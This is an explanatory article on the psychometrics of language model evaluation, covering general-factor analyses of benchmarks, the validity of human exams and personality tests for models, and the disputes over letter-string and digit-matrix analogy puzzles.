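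Suppose two tests draw on the same trait. Since α is constant and the two ε terms are unrelated, only the trait ξ can make the scores rise and fall together. When the trait and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Factor analysis does the reverse and estimates the loadings from a table of correlations. It also shows when one trait is not enough. If maths tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, and so do history tests, but a maths test and a history test correlate at only 0.2, the model needs a second trait.

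A single dimension accounts for much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. Krakauer found positive correlations between every pair of eight benchmarks. On the five with the most complete data, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider range of tests, including video and computer use.

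Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A high score on a maths benchmark therefore predicts high scores on tests of other subjects nearly as well as it predicts high scores on other maths tests. This is evidence that the benchmarks have poor discriminant validity, meaning that they don't clearly separate one capability from another.

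The second dimension in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant. Models at one end were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this description as Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

### General capability, size or effort

The equation doesn't show what ξ is. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives success at many tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Either would make scores rise together. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. This matters for forecasting because,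 if the contingent explanation is right, developers must work on each improvement separately, and a rising average is weak evidence of progress on tasks that nobody has worked on.

A third possibility is that ξ mostly reflects a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, or the amount of computation used to train it. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. A researcher would check for any other connection between the two by comparing children of the same age.

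Krakauer similarly subtracted the trend over release dates, which lowered the share of variation due to the main dimension from 90% to 77%, so models released at about the same time still tend to be consistently strong or consistently weak. Once the general dimension is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer argues that this shows skills trade off against each other, but the arithmetic would produce a similar average anyway. After a roughly equal shared component is subtracted from five scores, the remainders must sum to about zero, which forces their correlations to average about −0.25.

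The evidence on model size is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) studied downloadable models and found that the best scores rose mainly because models were trained with more computation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors from benchmark results, and only one, truthfulness and following instructions, clearly correlated with size. On the other seven, the best models were fairly small and had training that closely matched the skill. However, that study's statistical method spreads variation across factors, which can hide a general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow.

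If making a model larger improves it at almost everything, then size is a cause of general capability, not a competing explanation for high scores. But if a score for a narrower ability, such as maths, mostly reflects size, it is weak evidence of that specific ability.

### Separating size from capability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate the effects of model size and capability on benchmark scores, using the results of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor rose with model size, which Kearns took as a sign that it reflected size rather than a capability.

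In Kearns's alternative, size influences several capabilities, and these in turn influence the scores:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = λ × capability + ε

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with capability, since accuracy levels off near 100% at the top and near the guessing rate at the bottom. With these changes, the analysis found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third on tasks that require tracking many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

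Other results in the thesis suggest that the S-shaped curve, not the information about size, broke up the general factor. A version with the curve but without size found almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of equal size, those that did well on one task still tended to do well on the others, perhaps because some had trained on more data.

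Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one group of tasks at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18. Using the lowest 80% of the left-out scores, Kearns fitted how those scores related to the estimated capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's model and 1.473 for an earlier method that estimates capabilities from the scores alone. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from one group.

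Predictions from size alone were far worse, with an average error of 3.561, and were less accurate than both other methods on all 19 groups. Scores on other tasks evidently contain useful information about a model beyond its size. But all 19 groups were multiple-choice tasks from one benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could predict scores on a different kind of benchmark.

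## Why exams and psychological tests made for people may not fit machines

Kearns estimated models' capabilities by comparing them with one another. Companies often prefer a scale made for people, and announce, for example, that a model beat 90% of the candidates in an exam. Such a figure seems clear only because readers know roughly what a person with that result can do.

### GPT-4's exam results

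OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's results on more than thirty exams and problem sets. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile, meaning that about 90% of candidates score lower. The previous model, GPT-3.5, was at about the 10th. To limit the effect of leaked questions, OpenAI also scored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower of the two results.

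GPT-4's other exam results are strangely uneven. It scored at about the 99th percentile in the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, but between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a maths competition for pupils up to tenth grade, and 60 on the AMC 12, a harder one for older pupils. Each has only 25 questions, so luck may explain part of the gap, but a pupil would rarely score twice as high on the harder paper.

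The bar exam result became the most famous. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the 90% came from. The exam's makers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source. The figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below the average candidate. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups, assuming for the last two groups that scores follow a bell curve.

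| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile follows from simple arithmetic. About 62% of first-time candidates score below 298, and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. So of every 69 who pass, 31 score below GPT-4, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

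When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of GPT-4's bar exam, the model scored 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%. The essay marks are more doubtful. The lawyers who marked the essays compared them with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guide, reported no training as bar examiners, and at first knew whose essays they were marking. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

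A more careful company could easily have avoided the flattering comparison group and still used a human exam. The gap between GPT-4's results on the two halves of the exam is a deeper problem. People who do well on multiple choice usually do well on essays too, so examiners can add up the marks and treat the total as a measure of legal skill. GPT-4 beat 69% of successful candidates on multiple choice but only 15% on the essays, so its total doesn't accurately describe its performance on either half.

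Newer models have surpassed these percentiles. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a model that answered every question correctly on a published Law School Admission Test, an exam on which GPT-4 had scored at about the 88th percentile. But performance has remained uneven across legal tasks. According to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers by 14 to 25 points on average in three Indian law exams with fixed answers. On written papers from the exam for advocates who file cases in India's Supreme Court, all five graders gave the model a lower total than the human candidate. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese law, reports that most strong models still do better on judicial exam questions than at advising clients.

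### How a test gets its meaning

Sühr and colleagues call it an error to infer human traits from a language model's scores on tests made for people. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument starts with how psychologists make a test. They choose a trait, such as open-mindedness, and a population, such as English-speaking adults. They write questions that should reflect the trait in those people, try them on a sample, and use factor analysis to check that the answers vary together as expected under the theory. They drop or rewrite the questions that don't fit and try again. By the end, psychologists know what a score means for a member of that population and can use it to predict how the person will behave.

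Exam boards similarly try out questions on students and discard those that fail to separate stronger students from weaker ones, as Roschelle explains in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*. A question that every law graduate gets right doesn't help rank them, so the board drops it, even if it tests something every lawyer needs to know. The remaining questions distinguish between people, but nobody has checked whether they distinguish good models from bad ones.

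Since a language model doesn't belong to the population, Sühr and colleagues continue, we can't assume that the questions relate to the trait in models as they do in people, or that models have the trait at all. The trait may not exist in models because psychologists defined it by observing creatures with bodies and social lives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give an example of the first problem. Some intelligence tests measure speed because quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

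This argument shows that a calibration based on people may not hold for models, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does. Some evidence comes from attempts to save money by using models in place of students to calibrate new exam questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case in which the questions' difficulty for people ranged from −2 to 2 and the estimates based on models had a typical error of 1.90. If the questions were spread evenly over that range, rating them all as average would have given an error of only about 1.15. The models did better at ranking the questions by difficulty, so part of the error may be because they were stronger than the students and every question was easier for them.

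### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property that a test relates to the same trait in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues use a standard definition. Let X be the score, ξ the trait and g a group. The test is invariant if, for every trait level y,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the probability distribution of the scores. In words, once a tester knows a subject's trait level, knowing the subject's group gives no further help in predicting the score. A maths question that relies on the rules of cricket would fail this condition for English and American pupils, because English pupils would do better on it than Americans who were just as good at maths.

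Suppose a test item measures a trait whose level, ξ, runs from 0 to 1, and the typical score is 0.2 + 0.8ξ in people but 0.7 + 0.1ξ in models. A model with none of the trait would still typically score 0.7, perhaps because the wording gives the answer away to a system trained on most of the internet. A score of 0.72 then means a trait level of 0.65 in a person but only 0.20 in a model, so a tester who applied the human formula to the model would greatly overestimate its trait level.

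Above a trait level of about 0.71, where the two lines cross, the human formula underrates models instead. A model with the highest possible level would score 0.80, which the formula converts to 0.75. The item is also poorly suited to comparing models with each other, because a score difference of 0.01, which luck could easily produce, corresponds to a tenth of the trait's whole range.

Researchers test for invariance by fitting the latent-variable model to each group's answers separately and checking whether the intercepts and loadings differ by more than chance would explain. A weaker form, called metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. It lets a tester compare language models with each other and people with each other on the same scale, but not compare a person with a language model.

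Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds even between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry, so an improvement in law adds nearly six times as much to the overall score as an equal improvement in chemistry. A company could therefore raise a model's MMLU score by training it on law, but the higher score would not show that the model had become more intelligent in general.

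Translation can also break invariance. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of benchmark items for models in English and in other languages, after allowing for differences in overall difficulty. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems, were significantly harder or easier in the other language, as were 31.8% of MMLU items. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Poor translations cause problems in tests of people too, but if changing the language can break invariance among models, nobody should assume that it holds across the larger step from people to models.

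### A personality test given to GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues also tried the check on a real test, a questionnaire that scores people on five personality traits. For one item, respondents rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item is supposed to reflect open-mindedness, and its loading on that trait was 0.60 among 470 people. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, here 36%. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6% of the variation. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

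This result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people. One person who filled in the form 100 times would also give nearly the same answers each time. The remaining variation would come from mood or carelessness, not from differences in personality, so the loadings would probably be low too. The researchers admit that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that they also found no invariance in earlier experiments where the model played different characters.

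Average scores close to those of people are weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality, though some studies have relied on them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66 in one large sample, so any set of answers that averages near the middle will look human. Personality questionnaires also reverse some of their items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A program that answered 4, "agree a little", to everything would get 4 on the ordinary items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones. If there were equal numbers of each, it would average 3 on every trait and look human by this measure.

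An experiment supports a theory only if its results could have contradicted that theory. The results of this experiment could hardly have done so, because researchers who found unusual averages could have said that the model had an unusual personality.

### Right definitions and wrong examples

Exams can be defended differently, because they test ability, and a program that always picks the same option will fail. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. A teacher can't check how a pupil would judge every possible poem, but a few questions about haiku are enough. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example reveals the mistake.

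Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in H that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A person who answers every question in S correctly therefore understands the concept. A model, however, may have an interpretation outside H that agrees with f* on S but differs elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

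They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Their definitions support the weaker claim that an exam works for both if models and people share the same set of interpretations. It can also work when the sets differ, as long as none of the models' misunderstandings would pass it. An examiner who knew how models go wrong could choose questions to catch those errors, as teachers do with pupils.

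To test whether models have potemkin understanding, the researchers asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models failed about 40% of the time both at producing an example under given constraints and at editing one. They did better at judging whether an example fitted the concept, getting about 27% wrong. The paper reports this rate as 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

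That last sequence would be very odd in a person. The overall rates are harder to interpret. The researchers print examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but no people did the same tasks, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Reciting a definition may be a poor test of understanding even for people, since plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one. The researchers anticipated this and counted only concepts that a model had both defined and applied correctly several times, but its results on further questions improved only modestly.

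They also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step, did so at most 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to MMLU questions they had got right, then marked both their own answers and deliberately wrong ones. About 31% of the marks were not what they should have been, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

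All these models are now old. The leading models of 2026 were much more consistent on Kelly and colleagues' easy prompts. But that test didn't compare how models define concepts with how they use them, and potemkin understanding may persist in harder material. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions can be expected to get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. They object to what people infer from the score about other tasks.

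### Expecting a model's skills to go together like a person's

Vafa and Mullainathan, who worked on the potemkin study, had earlier examined how people make those inferences. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then asked again. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

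For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict, such as expecting success in one science to carry over to a related one. These expectations were often wrong. Llama 2, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a simple sum wrong.

The researchers estimated how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. When mistakes mattered no more than missed opportunities, GPT-4 came first. When mistakes mattered much more, it came last, because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. But the differences in the second comparison were tiny, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expectations also came from a program trained on the survey, not from people who had seen these models'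 answers.

An additional experiment bears more directly on human exams. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them, and predicted how the same subject would do on another question. Their predictions were more accurate for people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) presents this as a main finding and quotes Rambachan as saying that models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". The evidence is weaker than the article suggests, because only 15 people supplied the human answers and the researchers themselves describe the experiment as small. Still, the result is what one would expect if people judge machines by rules they learned from dealing with other people. Rambachan thinks people may get better at predicting how models will do with practice.

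### Norms from a narrow group of people

The human data used for comparison may also be flawed. *Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, objects to studies that check whether models organise concepts as people do. The people in these studies come mostly from Western countries, and culture influences how people think as well as what they think about. The paper argues that a model trained on text from the whole world should not be expected to match people from one part of it.

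The first half of this argument is sound, and it applies to comparisons among people as well. The second half assumes that worldwide training data gives a model a worldwide outlook. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers asked four leading models how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour. The differences between societies in the models' answers were less than half the size of those measured in people. When the prompt named no society, the answers most resembled those for the United States. Everyday norms aren't the same as concepts, and the human data came from convenience samples, but the finding suggests that a Western comparison group may fit current models better than the position paper assumes. That group would still be a bad standard, but for a different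 reason, since a model could match it closely and still be wrong about most of the world.

### Validating human tests or abandoning them

None of these objections applies to an exam used only as a sample of tasks. If a tester picks 500 words at random from a Spanish dictionary and a model translates 450 of them correctly, the model can translate about 90% of the dictionary. This calculation doesn't depend on a hidden trait or on calibration with people, so it works for both students and machines. The heart-rate comparison doesn't fit this use of a test, because a model really does translate the words, while a robot has no pulse. However, exam boards don't choose questions at random, and most people who care about a model's bar exam result want to know something other than how it would do on next year's exam.

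A failure of invariance also doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. In the worked example, the human formula underrated the best models. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) warns of two ways to underrate a model. The model may have a capability but fail the test because of an incidental requirement, or it may succeed by a method that people don't use, and critics may dismiss the success for that reason alone. The strange profile of GPT-4's exam results is a reason to expect that human tests will overrate models in some cases and underrate them in others.

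Human comparisons are also hard to avoid. A claim that a model diagnoses illnesses at "human level" is meaningless unless someone specifies which people and has them do the same task. Sühr and colleagues partly agree. They write that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative, and that anyone who uses a word like "intelligence" for machines must show that the scores fit what psychologists know about intelligence in people. Researchers can hardly show that without human data.

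The case against human tests therefore contains a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that nobody should infer a trait from a model's score on a human test before checking that the test measures that trait in models. Wang and colleagues hold roughly this view. They want to keep the methods of psychological testing and adapt the tests. For instance, they would drop awareness of one's own feelings from the definition of emotional intelligence and keep the ability to recognise and respond to other people's. The evidence supports the weak claim well, since models often have one skill without another that accompanies it in people.

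The strong claim that researchers should stop using human tests and develop new ones needs more support than it has. Those who make it point to the harm misleading scores can do, and cite three American lawyers whom a judge punished for quoting court cases that an AI system had invented. But nothing suggests that the lawyers trusted the system because a model had passed the bar exam. Human exams are also practical, since experts have already written the questions and thousands of people have answered them.

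Tests made for machines would face the same main difficulties, which Sühr and colleagues leave open. Every such test has to be calibrated on some population, and it isn't clear what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of the same few, so they can't be treated as independent samples. It also isn't settled whether a model counts as one individual or as a whole population, since it can answer differently each time and play many characters. Researchers would also have to find out which traits are worth measuring in machines. Anxiety may not be a meaningful trait in a model, while a tendency to make things up, which in people is mostly a symptom of illness, may matter a great deal.

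Unlike psychologists, people who test machines can retrain a model to strengthen a supposed capability and see whether the score rises, or erase its memory of a test and give the test again with the options in a different order. This advantage could speed up the work, but it may still be too slow. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and needed decades of experiments to establish it. Human memory didn't change during that time, but language models change so quickly that a test calibrated on this year's models may not fit next year's.

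## Two disputed cases: analogies and theory of mind

In 2022 and 2023, researchers reported that language models could match people on tests of two abilities that psychologists regard as central to human thought. One was reasoning by analogy, recognising a pattern of relationships in one situation and applying it to another. The other was theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, to others. When critics made small changes to the test items, the models did much worse on both. Researchers have since argued over whether the models lack these abilities or only have trouble with something else the altered items require.

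### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. One kind, the digit matrix, is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell empty. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. The researchers invented these puzzles for the study, modelling them on a well-known intelligence test that uses shapes, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers. GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, though the best student solved them all.

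In a letter-string problem, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. The expected answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students on these problems, and its accuracy tended to be lower on the same types of problem as theirs, with a correlation of 0.70 across the types. On analogies between whole stories, however, 54 students clearly outperformed GPT-3.

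GPT-3 also failed a problem that psychologists had written for children. The child has to move gumballs from one bowl to another that is out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children are more likely to find a good method if they first hear a story about a genie who has to move jewels between two bottles. After reading the genie story, GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense, but it could match the main elements of the story to those of the problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 probably lacked physical understanding, not the ability to see the analogy. They also noted that the children had real objects in front of them, which probably helped.

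De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replicated GPT-3's digit-matrix results with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download.

### The puzzle in a reordered alphabet

Letter-string puzzles had been on the internet for years, so GPT-3 may have learned from examples of them. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) made those examples less likely to help by printing a fictional alphabet at the top of each problem. It used all 26 letters and began x y l k w b f z, followed by t n j r q a h. They also made some of the changes skip a letter.

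| Version | Example | String to change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Reordered alphabet | x y l k → x y l w | t n j r | t n j q |
| Reordered, skipping a letter | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r | t n j a |

With both alterations, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of answers right on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Neither requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

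The accuracy of 121 students at the University of Washington stayed high throughout. Hodel and West showed Webb their altered problems before testing any students, and Webb expected students to find them much harder too. Most perturbation tests lack a comparison with people, which here answers the objection that the altered problems were harder for everybody.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then ran a similar study with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (2026), the 136 human participants did significantly better than any of the models, whose accuracy fell even when the alphabet was only slightly different.

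### The counting reply

A change that makes a test no harder for people can still make it harder for a language model. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles require counting. To see that t n j r should become t n j a, the solver has to find r in an unfamiliar alphabet and move along two places. Language models of the time were notoriously bad at counting. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the fictional alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time. On this view, counting was an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires besides the capability it is meant to measure.

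The researchers checked this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program to look up each letter's position, found that v and m were two places apart, and counted two places on from f to get t. Nobody had told it to use a program or that positions mattered.

For the human baseline, 99 people solved problems with a step of one letter and 97 others solved problems with a step of two. Without code, GPT-4 scored 21.7%, far below the human average, but with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to run any code, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering also helped, but much less. The results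 were nearly the same with a second fictional alphabet that the researchers had made up themselves, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

Matching people was a modest achievement here. GPT-4 with code got 58% of 120 problems right in the 2024 version of the study. With a step of two letters, it got only half right, and people averaged 51.5%. Hodel and West's students had done well on such problems, so GPT-4 might have looked worse beside them. Webb's participants were recruited online and received $3 for a session of up to ten minutes, while the students received course credit. Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with.

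Some of the errors were also reasonable answers. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The official rule is to put the letters into the order of the fictional alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But the example also fits a rule of swapping the second and fourth letters, which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's first study. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in the journal version of the paper, put GPT-4's figure at 38%. By either figure, GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule about as often as people's did, although the people worked on a different set of problems.

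The errors give the counting reply some further support. GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence with a step of two letters, each time assuming that the step was one instead of using a program to measure it. It measured the step in the tenth problem and got the answer right.

### Failures that counting doesn't explain

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the counting reply. They argue that a solver doesn't need to know that r is the twelfth letter, only what it means for one letter to follow another in the alphabet provided. GPT-4 seemed to meet this requirement. When tested on reordered alphabets, it always gave the correct next letter and gave the correct previous letter at least 97% of the time. They add that the inventors of letter-string puzzles never meant them to involve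 arithmetic.

The two sides tested different skills. Naming a letter's neighbour is easier than measuring the gap between two letters, and other models have also done worse at naming the letter two places away than the adjacent one. The counting reply is therefore convincing for problems that skip a letter, but less so for those that don't. A puzzle can require counting even if its inventors didn't intend it to.

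In Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, 263 people and the three GPT models tried letter-string analogy problems in ordinary, reordered and symbol alphabets. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% correct across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy hardly changed between alphabets, while the models' fell on the reordered and symbol ones. The contrast was weaker on problems with an added change, such as reversing the order of the letters. People got only 36% of those right, so human reasoning on these problems isn't very robust either.

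Digit matrices provided better evidence against the counting reply because they don't involve an alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell gave them to 301 people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in one version put the blank in a random cell instead of always the last. People's accuracy was 72% on the original version and 77% on the new one, but GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference for people or the models, so unfamiliar characters weren't the cause. GPT-4 also located the blank correctly in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it hadn't failed to notice where the blank was.

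Even this drop might not mean that GPT-4 failed at analogy. A model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which is what its training rewards, but to fill one in the middle it has to use numbers that come after the blank. Lewis and Mitchell also told the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, so GPT-4 couldn't work through the grid in writing. Still, someone who had seen only its 81% score would have expected it to cope with a blank in another cell.

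The last experiment used 18 story problems, in which the solver chooses which of two stories is the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second, whereas 245 people were 78% accurate in both orders. If order had no effect on GPT-4, the five answers that changed would all change in the same direction about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence alone, but GPT-4 had shown the same bias in Webb's original data, with 16 right when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second.

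### Children, adults and symbols

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models on simple letter-string analogies. Each attempted five problems in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The researchers ran each model about 55 times on slightly shifted versions of the problems.

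| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

On the Latin alphabet alone, GPT-4o appears to match adults and do far better than children. But the children, unlike GPT-4o, had learned something that worked equally well in any alphabet. This is the clearest case in the dispute of a score that misleads because the test used familiar material.

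Counting explains part of the drop. Some of the models had trouble naming the letter or symbol two places away, which one of the five problems required. But Claude 3.5 found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, and its analogy score still fell by 22 points between Latin and symbols. The models also made a mistake that the children and adults never did. After seeing a b change to a c, they sometimes changed g h to g c, copying the letter instead of the relationship. This "literal" answer made up 13% of GPT-4o's responses.

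Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, enough for an answer but not for written reasoning. The limit makes the comparison fair to the children, who had no special aids, but it also means the results apply only to models that answer immediately, whereas models now normally reason at length before replying.

Results on other new problems were more mixed. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, invented problems that link words to symbols. In one, a horse is four asterisks, an ant is six exclamation marks, a chicken is two exclamation marks, and the solver has to work out what a human is. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and asterisks stand for mammals, so the answer is two asterisks. The best models matched people on these problems and beat them on some of the hardest. But in a related set of problems, changing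 the order of the examples or adding an irrelevant one affected the models more than it affected people. The researchers concluded that models can reach human-level results on difficult analogies but probably don't work them out the way people do.

### Newer models on the reordered alphabet

Models have since become much better at Webb's version of the reordered-alphabet puzzles. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 600 problems with a step of one letter and 600 with a step of two.

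| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that Webb's participants averaged on the harder set, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. The claim that language models can't solve these puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet is therefore out of date, although GLM-5.3, a recent model, still did badly.

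The scores don't show who was right about counting. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, and GPT-5.4 may simply have become good at counting, as Webb's explanation would predict. The fictional alphabet had also been public for about three years, so some models may have trained on these puzzles. A model's score on a newly shuffled alphabet would be better evidence.

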